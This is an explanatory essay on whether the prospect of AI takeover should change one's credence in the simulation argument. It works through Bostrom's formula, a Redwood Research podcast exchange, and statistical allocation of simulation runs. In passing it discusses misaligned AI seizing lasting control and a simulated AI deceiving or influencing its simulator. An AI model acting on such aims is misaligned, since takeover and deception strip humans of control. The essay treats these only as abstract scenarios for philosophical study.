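# AI takeover and the simulation argument: weighting simulated observers by measure or by importance

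## The simulation argument and the question AI takeover raises for it

The simulation argument concerns the possibility that the world we see is a computer simulation and that we, with our experiences and memories, are part of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argued that if civilisations like ours often survive long enough to become very powerful, and if some of them want to simulate people like us, then simulated people vastly outnumber all others and we should expect to be simulated too. He did not argue that these conditions hold or that we live in a simulation.

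A newer question is how the prospect of an AI takeover affects that expectation. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own gain lasting control of a civilisation's future against their makers' wishes. If this happens to nearly every civilisation that builds such systems, someone elsewhere running simulations to find out whether takeovers happen would learn almost nothing from simulating us, and would do better to spend the computing power on a civilisation whose fate is uncertain. It seems to follow that the surer we are of a takeover here, the less we should think that we live in a simulation. Most parts of this inference come from Bostrom. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed the idea behind it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where Greenblatt gave reasons not to rely on it.

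### Bostrom's argument

Base reality is the world that no one is simulating. A simulator is whoever runs a simulation containing people in our apparent situation, and could be a civilisation descended from humans, an alien civilisation or an AI. Bostrom mainly had in mind ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation simulates its own past in enough detail that the simulated people have experiences.

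That last clause depends on an assumption Bostrom calls substrate-independence, that a mind does not have to run on brain tissue. On this assumption, a computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain closely enough, say down to the individual synapse, would have experiences too. Bostrom takes this as given. Anyone who rejects it can conclude that we are not simulated, since on their view simulated people feel nothing, and we plainly do.

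The argument also depends on computing power. Bostrom collects estimates of what it takes to run a human brain, which range from about 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and uses them to estimate that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built with nanotechnology that engineers have already sketched, might perform 10^42 operations per second. It could therefore simulate all of that history in a second with about a millionth of its capacity. Simulating the physical surroundings adds little computation, because the simulator has to fill in fine detail only where somebody is about to look. These figures are rough, but Bostrom says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much. He calls a civilisation with this capacity "posthuman", by which he means only that it has most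 of the technology that known physics permits.

The rest is counting. Let

- f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage;
- N be the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs;
- H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage;
- f_sim be the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

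An average civilisation contributes H people who live in base reality. It also contributes f_P × N × H people who live in simulations, because it has a chance f_P of reaching the stage where it runs N simulations with H people in each. Dividing the simulated people by the total, and cancelling H, gives

f_sim = (f_P × N) / (f_P × N + 1)

Bostrom then writes N as f_I × N_I, where f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and N_I is the average number that the interested ones run.

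Here is one case with numbers. Say that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those takes an interest, and that each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. Then N is 10,000, f_P × N is 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Both fractions were small, and nearly everyone still lives in a simulation. To bring f_sim down to one half with the same million simulations, the product of f_P and f_I would have to fall to one in a million. Since the estimates of computing power make N_I far larger than a million, at least one of three things has to be true:

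1. f_P is close to zero: almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. f_sim is close to one: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The first alternative covers extinction, and also civilisations that collapse or stay at their current level of development indefinitely. The second requires more than a general loss of interest in ancestor simulations, because a few enthusiasts with a planet-sized computer could run enough of them to make up for everyone else. Either practically every well-off individual in practically every civilisation able to run these simulations has lost the wish to do so, or the civilisations ban them and enforce the ban. Bostrom allows that ancestor simulations might have no scientific value to minds so far beyond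 ours.

The takeover inference belongs under this second alternative because it is a claim about what simulators would find worth running. It covers only histories in which AI is bound to win, rather than all histories.

*Simulation expectation* (Thomas) points out that the Simulation Argument is not an argument that we are simulated, and Bostrom's own credences support this. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* (Harris) reports that he later defended a probability of about 20% for the third, that we are simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom says that we lack very strong evidence for or against any of the three, and that many people who hear the argument find it obvious which one is true but disagree about which.

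The formula has a flaw that went unnoticed for some years. It uses a single H for every civilisation, which assumes that those that go on to run simulations had the same population beforehand as those that never do. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* how misleading this can be. Their example is a universe with two civilisations. In the first, 999 billion people live and die without reaching the posthuman stage. The second reaches it after only one billion people and then runs nine simulations of its past. With f_P at one half and N at nine, the formula gives an f_sim of 82%. The true figure is nine billion out of 1,009 billion, or less than 1%.

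Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs, either of which they consider sufficient. One is to assume that the two sorts of civilisation do not differ astronomically in population; a limit of a factor of one million is enough. The other is to count only observers in our position. For this they use a person's "computer age birth rank", which ranks all births by how close in time they are to the building of the first one-megahertz processor. Every history has at most one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts, so long-lived civilisations no longer dominate the count. The second repair is more useful here because our own case depends on the simulated share, the fraction of observers in a given apparent situation who live in simulations, and "living shortly before or during the arrival of powerful AI" is one such situation.

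### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to a credence that we are simulated ourselves. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose we know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing else we know makes our own experiences more or less likely than anyone else's to be simulated. Under the principle, our credence that we live in a simulation should then also be x, or in symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

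Bostrom's illustration comes from genetics. Suppose that x% of the population carries a certain sequence in a part of their DNA that has no visible effect, and that the sequence isn't correlated with any noticeable trait. Someone who has never taken a gene test should think there is an x% chance that they carry it, even though the carriers are all different people with different lives. Bostrom also has a betting argument: if nearly all people live in simulations and everybody bets that they do, nearly everybody wins. Some philosophers are unpersuaded by the larger argument. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, challenges its presuppositions and finds no good reason to believe its conclusion.

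The principle applies only if we have no information bearing on which group we are in, and the takeover inference depends on our having such information. Bostrom and Kulczycki use the term "defeater" for a more specific fact about our position, together with empirical grounds for thinking that most observers in that position do not live in simulations. They know of no real defeater, but they give an invented example. Suppose we had reason to believe that every civilisation that ever runs ancestor simulations starts within a year of its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulated civilisation that has not caught up within a few years. We would then have evidence that we live in base reality, because we still cannot run ancestor simulations several decades after our first such processor.

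The takeover inference proposes a more specific fact about us, that AI takeover is practically certain in our civilisation. It treats this as evidence that we are not simulated, on the grounds that simulators skip such civilisations. Either claim can fail independently of the other. We may not be able to know that takeover is certain here, and simulators may not tend to skip civilisations where it is.

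Counting observers also requires deciding what to count. Measure is the general word for how much of an observer or a world there is, whether by number of observers, running time or some other weight. Bostrom counts individual observers. He considers simulations in which only one person has a real mind and everyone else is faked, and says there would have to be about 100 billion of these for every ancestor simulation before most simulated people lived in the single-mind kind. Other writers use "measure" for a share of everything that exists. A commenter under *Are we so good to simulate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed with very little confidence that simulations run for science or trade make up more than one part in 100,000 of all measure. Even with a share that small, most observers in our situation could live in such simulations, because people in our situation presumably make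 up a tiny share of everything too.

Bostrom's principle applies when we already know the fraction of observers who are simulated. We usually do not, so we also have to decide how the number of observers in a world should affect our credence that it is the actual one. There are two competing assumptions about this.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the actual observers in some class you count as relevantly like you. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one observer if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, and you are one of the observers created. If the class contains only these observers, your credence in heads stays at one half, because at least one observer would exist either way.

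The self-indication assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers there might have been. It favours worlds in proportion to how many observers like you they contain. In the coin case, your credence in heads falls to one third.

Hypotheses about simulations can differ greatly in how many observers like us they imply. If simulators run histories like ours a million times on one hypothesis and never on another, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about a million before any other argument is considered.

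### The exchange between Shlegeris and Greenblatt

Redwood Research, where Shlegeris and Greenblatt both work, published the podcast on January 4, 2026, after about five months of editing. The organisation works mainly on reducing the risk of AI takeover. The relevant passage lasts a few minutes in a nearly four-hour conversation, and an AI edited the transcript for clarity, so the exact wording should not be given much weight.

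Greenblatt thinks that if we are in a simulation, it is most plausibly run by a future alien civilisation that wants to know what happens to other civilisations when very powerful AI arrives. It might want to know this for science, to learn how things are distributed across the universe, or for acausal trade. Acausal trade is bargaining between parties who can never communicate, where each side acts on its best model of what the other would do in return. Unlike in Bostrom's ancestor simulations, the simulator in these science or trade simulations is studying strangers. Bostrom's formula still applies if N stands for the average number of times that anyone simulates a history of a given kind, but our own survival is then much less closely linked to the number of simulations of us.

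Greenblatt says we are probably in a simulation of this sort, but quickly qualifies this. Once one has thought through very large or infinite universes, he says, "probability" becomes less clear-cut and more a matter of philosophy and decision theory. One can redefine the word so that "we are probably in a simulation" makes sense again, but the sentence then means something rather different. Shlegeris goes further and calls himself an anti-realist about probability. He thinks the distribution over universes that one believes in is partly a matter of preference, like morality. He mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, thinks this view is crazy.

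Shlegeris then makes the first of the four claims that matter here. If each simulation takes a lot of computing power, a simulator who wants to estimate how often AI takeover occurs should start more runs from points where the outcome is still uncertain, rather than run every history from start to finish. It might also shut down a run once the result is clear. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling. Shlegeris compares it to how AlphaGo, the Go program, evaluates board positions. Greenblatt agrees, but tells Shlegeris that this affects his outlook on life "not very much."

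Greenblatt makes the second claim himself by extending the first to starting conditions. A simulator choosing which planets to run might skip the kind that always goes the same way ("another monkey planet. The monkeys always lose") and look at the lizard people instead. The monkeys in this joke represent humans, and the joke contains the whole takeover inference.

The effect of skipping doomed civilisations depends on how thoroughly simulators do it. Suppose they run a hundred simulations of civilisations whose fate is open for each such civilisation in base reality, but only one simulation of a civilisation doomed to takeover for every hundred that exist there. The simulated share of people is then 100/101 in open civilisations and 1/101 in doomed ones. But if they run a million simulations per open civilisation and a thousand per doomed one, the shares are 99.9999% and 99.9%. People on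 a doomed planet should then still be almost sure that they live in a simulation, even though simulators neglect doomed civilisations by a factor of a thousand. The inference therefore holds only if simulators pass over doomed civilisations almost completely.

The third claim is that simulations should in any case be weighted by their importance, rather than by asking what observers in our position, counted by measure, should expect to see. Greenblatt's reasoning is that the aim is to influence how the future goes overall, and that a simulator's sampling methods do not change what would be good for it to conclude from watching us.

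Fourth, Greenblatt grants the measure-based view for the sake of argument and claims that the inference still fails. Even if takeover were guaranteed, a simulator could want to run our history to learn what the AI systems that took over would end up valuing, which may depend on details of what happened beforehand. Takeover would then be overdetermined, happening under nearly every variation in those details, while its consequences remained open. Greenblatt also rejects the reverse inference, that if we live in a simulation, our civilisation must be near a 50/50 balance between takeover and escape because that is where simulators would look. He says our history could be worth simulating even if it were settled in advance that AI posed no threat to human control, or that humans had no hope of preventing takeover.

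Greenblatt does not believe that takeover is nearly certain. Earlier in the podcast, he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not want, at about 35%. He puts the chance that AI development goes catastrophically wrong in any way at about 50%, which includes the 35% as well as authoritarian takeovers and other seizures of power by people who do terrible things with it. He does not count cases in which AI takes over but behaves reasonably.

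These numbers are credences, which measure our uncertainty rather than how settled the outcome is. Someone who cannot see a coin that has already landed is still right to give heads one half. Similarly, takeover could be overdetermined in our world, or overdetermined not to happen, while a well-informed person in it still gives takeover 35%. The takeover inference depends on how settled the outcome is from the simulator's position, and our own uncertainty is a poor guide to that.

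### What to believe and what to do

The exchange mixes two questions that need separate answers. The first is what credence we should have that we live in a simulation, and whether learning that takeover is certain should lower it. Bostrom's formula, the indifference principle, the two assumptions about observers and the first two of the four claims all concern this question. If Greenblatt is right about the word "probability", part of answering it is explaining what this credence refers to.

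The other question is how the possibility that we are in a simulation should affect what we do. Someone who is 99% sure of living in a short-lived simulation may still act mainly with the remaining 1% in mind, if their choices would shape a whole future only in base reality. Greenblatt's claim about importance answers this second question, although he presents it as a correction to the first. He accepts that simulators might sample in ways that change what we should expect to observe, at least on one way of counting, but denies that this should change how we act. Someone could therefore fully believe the takeover inference and still find that it changes none of their decisions. Both questions also depend on a prior factual one, which is whether anyone would be left to run simulations in a universe where AI usually takes over.

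## Who would run simulations after an AI takeover

The simplest version of the takeover inference holds that a takeover leaves nobody to run simulations, whichever histories are worth simulating. If nearly every civilisation loses control to its own AI, hardly any survive to run simulations, and we are probably in base reality. A passage in Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* seems to support this. He imagines that we discover some hazard on the way to advanced technology that destroys practically every civilisation that gets far enough. This would raise the probability of his first alternative, that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, and lower the probability of the other two, including the one on which we live in a simulation.

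A takeover is an unusual hazard, though, because it leaves an AI that controls the existing computers and can build more. A war fought with engineered plagues might leave nobody able to build a computer. Bostrom's posthuman stage is a level of technology, regardless of who controls it, and Bostrom and Kulczycki include "powerful simulation technologies" in that level. A civilisation whose AI takes over and then builds planet-sized computers has therefore become posthuman in Bostrom's sense and counts towards f_P.

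This is easy to miss because Bostrom also words the first alternative as a claim about our species, that humans are very likely to go extinct before reaching a posthuman stage. If an AI killed everyone soon after taking over, that claim would be true, and at least one of his three alternatives would hold, as his argument requires. But this would not rule out our being simulated, because the number of simulations would still depend on what the AI did next.

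If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it already exists, so a takeover in our own future cannot remove them. Even if a takeover here were certain, it could only be evidence about other civilisations. If it happens to us, perhaps it happens to most civilisations at our stage, including those whose survivors would otherwise have run simulations.

Takeovers remove the ancestor simulations that surviving humans would have run. An AI can still run ancestor simulations, since its past includes the people who built it, and anyone can run simulations of strangers for science or trade.

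### Counting simulations by who runs them

To see how much the loss matters, take the civilisations in base reality that reach our stage, and let

- p be the chance that such a civilisation undergoes an AI takeover;
- a be the average number of simulations like us that an AI-led successor runs;
- h be the average number that a human-led successor runs, where "human-led" covers any species that keeps control of its AI;
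- S be the expected number of simulations like us per real civilisation.

Then

S = p·a + (1 − p)·h

S replaces f_P × N in Bostrom's formula, so the simulated share is S/(S + 1) if real and simulated civilisations contain about the same number of people in our situation. Both a and h include simulations of strangers as well as of the simulator's own past. The formula leaves out civilisations that die out without a successor, which would add nothing to S.

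Suppose that AI-led successors run 1,000 simulations each and human-led ones run only 10, perhaps because humans have moral objections to them. If the probability of takeover, p, is 0.1, the expected number of simulations, S, is 100 + 9 = 109. If p is 0.9, S is 900 + 1 = 901. Making takeover more likely multiplies the number of simulations by about eight and raises the simulated share from 99.1% to 99.9%. Under these assumptions, the simplest inference gets the direction of the effect wrong.

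AI takeover lowers the simulated share most if AI-led successors never simulate anyone like us. Even then, if human-led successors run 1,000 simulations each and takeover happens 99% of the time, S is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the simulated share is 10/11, or 91%. Most people in our situation would therefore still be simulated, even though takeovers had eliminated 99% of the simulations.

The share moves so little because S is the ratio of simulated people to real ones. Real people make up 1/(S + 1) of the total, which stays small until S comes down to somewhere near one. With a at zero and h at 1,000, this takes a very high p:

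| Chance of takeover, p | Simulations per real civilisation, S | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If surviving civilisations ran a million simulations each, p would have to reach 0.999999 before the share of people in our situation who live in simulations fell to a half. All of this requires a to be practically zero, because S is nearly equal to a when takeover is nearly universal. If AI-led successors ran an average of one simulation of people like us, that share would be about a half.

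These figures treat p as a known frequency, with some civilisations losing control and others keeping it. But perhaps takeover either always happens or never does, and we give 99% credence to "always". With a at zero and h at 1,000, the expected value of S is still 10, but nobody is simulated if takeover always happens, and 1,000 out of every 1,001 people in our situation are simulated if it never does. The self-sampling assumption, applied to people in our situation, then gives a credence of about 1% that we live in a simulation. The self-indication assumption gives 91% again, because it multiplies the weight of the world without takeover by 1,001 to reflect that it contains 1,001 times as many people like us.

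So the simplest inference does work for someone who reasons by self-sampling and is nearly sure both that takeover is universal and that the resulting AIs would never simulate people like us. That person should conclude that we are probably in base reality. The belief about what the AIs would do is the most open to argument.

### Why an AI might want to simulate us

Miller and Turchin (2025) argue in *Our Reality* that takeovers produce simulators with a strong interest in people like us. Their simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", a common nickname for an AI that puts all the resources it can get into some arbitrary goal. The AI expands from its home planet and expects to run into others that have done the same. Knowing what these rivals are like would help it decide how much of its resources to devote to military capacity. AIs that could infer one another's values might also avoid destructive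 conflicts and begin to trade before they met.

The simulator cannot yet observe rival superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people, but it can study how they arise. Miller and Turchin claim that the range of minds evolution can produce is much narrower than the range of possible superintelligences. It would therefore make sense to simulate evolved species, see what each of them builds, and work out which superintelligences are common. The simulator would prefer to simulate the people about to build a superintelligence and stop before it appears. Simulating the superintelligence itself would take more computation, the superintelligence might find a way to influence the world outside, and others could treat the attempt as a hostile act.

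The thesis depends on four premises. The first is that we are likely to create a paperclip maximizer. The second is that humans are fairly typical of species that develop advanced technology, so such AIs arise often. The third is that these AIs would all devote a lot of resources to working out which rivals they will meet, because this is useful for almost any goal (an example of instrumental convergence). The fourth is that we should expect to be in whatever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

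In terms of the formula, Miller and Turchin are saying that p is high and a is enormous, since an AI with the resources of thousands of galaxies could run a great many simulations. On this view, the likelihood of takeover is a reason to think that we *are* simulated. Miller and Turchin's *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* repeats the claim as a letter to the simulator, and suggests that the simulator would gain valuable knowledge by cataloguing the AIs that civilisations like ours build.

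They list eight ways they could be wrong. Superintelligences might all reason about conflict in the same way, and so could predict one another without studying anyone's origins. Calculating directly which AIs evolved species tend to build might take less computation than simulating the species. Or intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the AI expects never to meet a rival. That last possibility weakens the military motive more than the commercial one, because partners in acausal trade do not need to meet. Shlegeris and Greenblatt assume that even a paperclip maximizer might engage in acausal trade.

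Another possibility is that an efficient simulation of the years before superintelligence contains no conscious observers, because the simulator may leave them out to save computation.

A comment under *Our Reality* points out that nobody simulates a car or an aeroplane molecule by molecule, because regularities allow simulations that need many orders of magnitude less computation. Likewise, a simulator that only wanted to know roughly what kind of AI humans would build could run a vast number of simplified models with nobody in them.

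Another commenter thinks that a simulation that uses little computing power could still contain people, since it might need only slightly more than it takes to run the brains of those directly involved in creating the AI. If small events affect which AI emerges, a simulator that wants precise answers also has to model many ordinary lives in some detail. Only simulations that contain people count towards a, but a can be large even if most simulations contain none. If an AI ran a million models and one in a thousand contained conscious people in our situation, a would still be 1,000.

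The remaining items on the list give less reason to think we are in base reality. If other simulators run huge numbers of simulations of people like us for other reasons, Miller and Turchin are wrong about who is simulating us, but we are still simulated. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many people like us both inside and outside simulations, with no simple ratio between them. Bostrom's FAQ suggests comparing densities instead, by taking the fraction of observers of each kind within a sphere as the sphere grows. Miller and Turchin also allow that we may not be in a simulation, but this denies their conclusion without giving a reason.

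Their last point is that we might not create a paperclip maximizer. This matters less than it seems because, as another commenter points out, an expanding AI that shared its makers' values would also want to know about its rivals. So would a human-led civilisation, which might hand such decisions to AI advisers or successors anyway. If both kinds of successor had this motive to the same degree, a would equal h, and S would be the same at every value of p. The motive would then be a reason to think that we are simulated, whatever the chance of takeover.

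The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that anyone, including AI agents, would have a sufficient motive to run such simulations in large numbers. If it were a research project, he asks why the researchers would simulate a total world instead of something very local in space and time. Replying later to the philosopher David Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2025) called it "extremely unlikely" that someone would create conscious humanlike simulations in the huge numbers the argument needs, and added that he did not mean 10% or 1%. He also thinks that the harder the project is, the more commitment it takes, along with a peculiar malice, since the simulators would be choosing to include things like malaria.

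An AI that had taken over might not need malice to run simulations that contain suffering. Indifference to the suffering would be enough if it wanted the results, which is one way a takeover could make such simulations more likely. A simulator might have to simulate a whole planet to find out which AI emerges from it, but this depends on how much small causes affect the outcome, which nobody knows.

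Under the self-indication assumption, we may well be simulated even if it is very unlikely that anyone runs these simulations. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that civilisations each run a billion simulations of observers like us, and that otherwise they run none. The odds are then about a thousand to one that we are simulated. Anyone who shares Godfrey-Smith's view of the motives for running simulations and finds this result absurd has a reason to doubt the self-indication assumption.

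### How many minds would be misled

The guess that science and trade simulations make up more than one part in 100,000 of all measure was a reply to an argument about resources. Running a brain takes about the same resources whether or not its owner is misled about where they are. It is hard to see why a future civilisation would devote far more resources to misled minds than to minds living in its actual world, so most minds should be right about where they are. The argument's author guesses that, on average, for any given apparent location, minds that correctly believe they are there outnumber those that are mistaken by at least a thousand to one. We seem to live on Earth shortly before the arrival of very powerful AI, so we probably do.

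Proponents of the argument can also answer Bostrom's point that simulating all of human history would take a tiny fraction of a future computer's capacity. A civilisation could do astronomically many things that each need very few resources, but its total resources are finite, so it will do only a few of them. The small amount of computing needed doesn't by itself show that simulating us would be among them.

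The main reply is that most minds can be right about where they are even if most of those who believe they are in one particular location are wrong. Suppose that 10^12 people live before simulations become practical, and that the civilisation later runs 10^18 minds, one in 10,000 of which is misled into thinking it lives in the earlier period. Nearly all minds are right about where they are, as the argument says. But 10^14 minds wrongly think they live in the earlier period and only 10^12 people really do, so 99% of those who think they live there are wrong.

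In answer to a similar example, the author asked why anyone would put a hundred times as many people into misleading simulations as ever lived in base reality. Here that would take only 0.01% of the minds the civilisation runs, though it sounds like a lot compared with the past population. The early population is fixed and small while the later one can be enormous, so the dispute is over whether anyone would devote such a fraction to simulating the past, or to simulating strangers at the same stage.

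The commenter who guessed about measure thinks that they would run simulations for science and trade, and guesses that perhaps half of these would roughly match our situation, in which very powerful AI seems close and people's decisions seem to influence how its arrival goes. Abstract reasoning would probably supply most of the information that a simulator needed for acausal trade. But each method of learning yields less the more it is used, so the commenter still expects many actual simulations. Ancestor simulations would be much rarer, possibly less than one part in a trillion of all measure.

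These fractions matter only in comparison with the share of people who are in our situation in base reality. In the example above, the early population is about one in a million of all minds. If we measure by head count, science and trade simulations that match our location would make up at least five in a million, so S would be at least 5 and at least 83% of people in our situation would be simulated. Ancestor simulations, at one part in a trillion, would add almost nothing. If the civilisation instead ran 10^30 minds, the early population would be one part in 10^18, and ancestor simulations alone would outnumber it a million to one. The commenter thinks that, in this case, ancestor simulations would be enough to defeat the argument without the other kinds.

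On the same figures, science and trade simulations outweigh ancestor simulations by a factor of ten million. Losing every human descendant who might have simulated us as ancestors would then make almost no difference to S. The commenter is very tentative about all this and says that uncertainty about the whole model makes the real probabilities much closer together than that ratio. The comparison supports the general claim that small fractions can be enough more strongly than it supports any particular fraction.

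### Whether ancestor simulations have a point

Sceptics argue more specifically that a superintelligence has no clear use for ancestor simulations. Even if it could learn a little from one, that would justify running it only if there were no better way to learn the same thing and no more valuable use for the computers, such as creating very happy minds or preparing for war or cooperation with other superintelligences. Most of the detail in a full simulation of our lives would be of no obvious interest to anyone. The argument also applies to human-led civilisations, which might have moral objections as well.

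This is a good reason to doubt that ancestor simulations are numerous, but a weaker reason to think that there are almost none. People today would be very interested in a simulation of how life began on Earth, even though the first organisms were far simpler than we are, and an AI might take a similar interest in the species that built it. A civilisation with plenty of computing power but little talent for philosophy might also simulate other civilisations to use their philosophical conclusions. That would be risky if the simulated people built an AI able to deceive the simulator, and simulating a few philosophers might take less computing power. But philosophers who knew that they were working for someone else would have a reason to deceive their employer, unlike people who thought they were solving the problems for themselves. Advanced AI systems might even simulate people as a by-product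 of running predictive models for unrelated purposes, without anyone having a motive to simulate us in particular.

The sceptics also object that Bostrom's argument relies on an unstated condition, that advanced civilisations would run *mostly* ancestor simulations. If they ran more simulations of other kinds with conscious beings in them, we would more likely be in one of those. In many of those, the inhabitants could tell that they were simulated. They might have no history, for example, or might be able to see the simulator. Our world has a coherent past that goes back to the Big Bang, and the sceptics take this as evidence that it is real.

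The fact that our world looks real is evidence that we are in base reality, but it doesn't establish the condition. Suppose that for every real civilisation there are ten simulated ones that look real and a million that obviously do not, all with the same population. Before looking around, we should give about one chance in a million to being in base reality. Seeing that our world looks real rules out the million, which raises the chance to 1/11, or 9%, so we are still probably simulated. That chance depends on the ratio of convincing simulations to real civilisations. Obvious simulations don't affect that ratio unless they use up computing power that would otherwise have gone to convincing ones.

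If the sceptics are right that ancestor simulations have little point, most simulations of people in our situation are presumably run by strangers who want to learn something. The number of these simulations does not depend on whether humans survive, but it is harder to estimate. Bostrom explains in his FAQ that he kept to ancestor simulations because his method is more solid for them. He thinks it is less clear that a principle of indifference applies when simulators create people very unlike their own ancestors, and he sees no obvious way to estimate how common such simulations are except by speculating about the simulators' motives. Simulators who want to learn something also have no reason to simulate every civilisation equally often.

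## How a simulator would choose which histories to run

The takeover inference is harder to dismiss if it allows that simulators exist and claims only that they have no reason to run histories whose outcome is already certain. How far that claim holds depends on how someone with a limited number of runs should divide them among possible histories. Statisticians worked out this kind of allocation long ago for surveys and nuclear physics.

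### What a single run can teach

The simulator that Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss wants to know the probability of AI takeover. It has a resource-intensive process whose runs end in takeover as often as takeover would really happen. The obvious plan is to run the process many times and take the fraction of runs that end in takeover. Estimating a quantity by random sampling is called a Monte Carlo method, after the casinos. *Monte Carlo Integration* traces these methods to Los Alamos in 1946, where Stanislaw Ulam suggested simulating the random paths of neutrons to help design the hydrogen bomb.

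Score a run 1 if it ends in takeover and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the chance of takeover. The average score is then p. The variance, which is the average squared distance of a score from that average, measures how much the runs differ from one another. A takeover run lies 1 − p away from the average and any other run lies p away, so

variance = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, and at p = 1 it is zero. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance, so it is 0.5, about 0.1 and zero in these three cases.

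An estimate from n runs has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's outcome (University of Arizona lecture notes, *Variance reduction*). After a hundred runs, the error in the estimated chance of takeover is about five percentage points if the true chance is 0.5, but only about one point if it is 0.99. To get the error down to one point, the simulator needs 2,500 runs in the first case and 99 in the second. It needs none if it already knows that takeover is certain.

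### Dividing the runs among kinds of planet

Greenblatt's joke about skipping the monkey planets concerns a simulator that can choose among several kinds of planet. The simulator knows how common each kind is and wants to estimate the overall rate of takeover. It can estimate the rate for each kind separately and then average the results, weighting each kind by its true frequency. This method, called stratified sampling, lets the simulator run some kinds more than others.

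For each kind of planet, let w be its frequency among real planets, σ the standard deviation of its outcomes and n the number of runs it gets. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of w²σ²/n over all the kinds. One more run of a given kind lowers that sum by about w²σ²/n². If an extra run would help more with the lizard people than with the monkeys, the simulator should move a run from the monkeys to the lizard people, and it should go on doing this until an extra run helps equally everywhere. That point comes when

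n is proportional to w × σ

so the number of runs should be proportional to frequency times standard deviation. The rule is called Neyman allocation after Jerzy Neyman, whose work on survey sampling in 1934 established the theory of optimal allocation decades before computers existed, according to *Variance Reduction Methods*.

Suppose there are 100 real doomed planets, where the chance of takeover is 0.99, and 100 real open planets, where it is 0.5. The simulator can do 1,000 runs, each with as many people in our situation as a real planet has. Because the two kinds are equally common, the simulator divides the runs in proportion to their standard deviations, which are 0.0995 for doomed planets and 0.5 for open ones. Doomed planets get 0.0995/0.5995 of the runs, or about 166, and open planets get the other 834.

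The simulated share is then 166/266, or about 62%, on doomed planets and 834/934, or about 89%, on open planets. If the simulator had divided its runs evenly, both shares would have been 500/600, or about 83%. So the inference is right about the direction, because people on a doomed planet are less likely to be simulated than people on an open one. But most people on doomed planets are still simulated, even though takeover there is 99% certain.

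At a takeover chance of exactly 1, the doomed planets' standard deviation (σ) is zero, so they get no runs and everyone on them lives in base reality. The simulated share on open planets rises to 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Between 0.99 and 1, σ shrinks with the square root of the chance of escape, so making escape a hundred times less likely cuts the number of runs by only about a factor of ten. The table gives the results for two budgets, with the open planets' takeover chance held at 0.5.

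| Chance of takeover on doomed planets | Runs of doomed planets, out of 1,000 | Simulated share on doomed planets | The same share with a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 375 | 79% | 99.97% |
| 0.99 | 166 | 62% | 99.94% |
| 0.999 | 59 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 0.9999 | 20 | 16% | 99.5% |
| 0.999999 | 2 | 2% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With 1,000 runs, people on doomed planets are more likely to be real than simulated once the chance of takeover passes about 0.997. With a million runs, 95% of them are simulated even if the chance of takeover is 0.999999. If simulators have the resources for many runs, near-certainty of takeover therefore gives little support to an inference that requires certainty.

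The rule's advantage is also smaller than one might expect. Its typical error is 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1.14 for an even split, which would need about 1,450 runs to do as well. A simulator that didn't care about an advantage of this size, or found an even split more convenient, would have no strong reason to neglect doomed planets.

Runs of different kinds may also need different amounts of computing. *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistical office, GUS, adjusts for this by dividing each kind's allocation by the square root of the computing one run needs. Suppose that a run of an open planet takes four units of computing and a run of a doomed planet takes only one, because its outcome is settled early and the simulator can stop. The simulator then has a reason to run more doomed planets. With 4,000 units, enough for 1,000 runs at four units each, it should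 run about 362 doomed planets and 910 open ones. If the shortened runs still include people in our situation, the simulated share on doomed planets rises from 62% to 78%.

### Correcting for uneven runs

A simulator that runs some kinds of planet more often than they occur cannot estimate the true takeover rate by simply counting takeovers. In the example, the 166 runs of doomed planets produce about 164 takeovers and the 834 runs of open planets produce about 417, so 58% of all runs end in takeover, although the true rate across real planets is 74.5%. To correct for this, the simulator can multiply each result by a sampling weight, which is the true frequency of that kind of planet divided by its frequency in the runs. Doomed planets make up half of the real planets and 16.6% of the runs, so each of their runs gets a weight of about 3. Each run of an open planet gets 0.6. The weighted takeovers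 come to 495 + 250 = 745 in 1,000, which matches the true rate.

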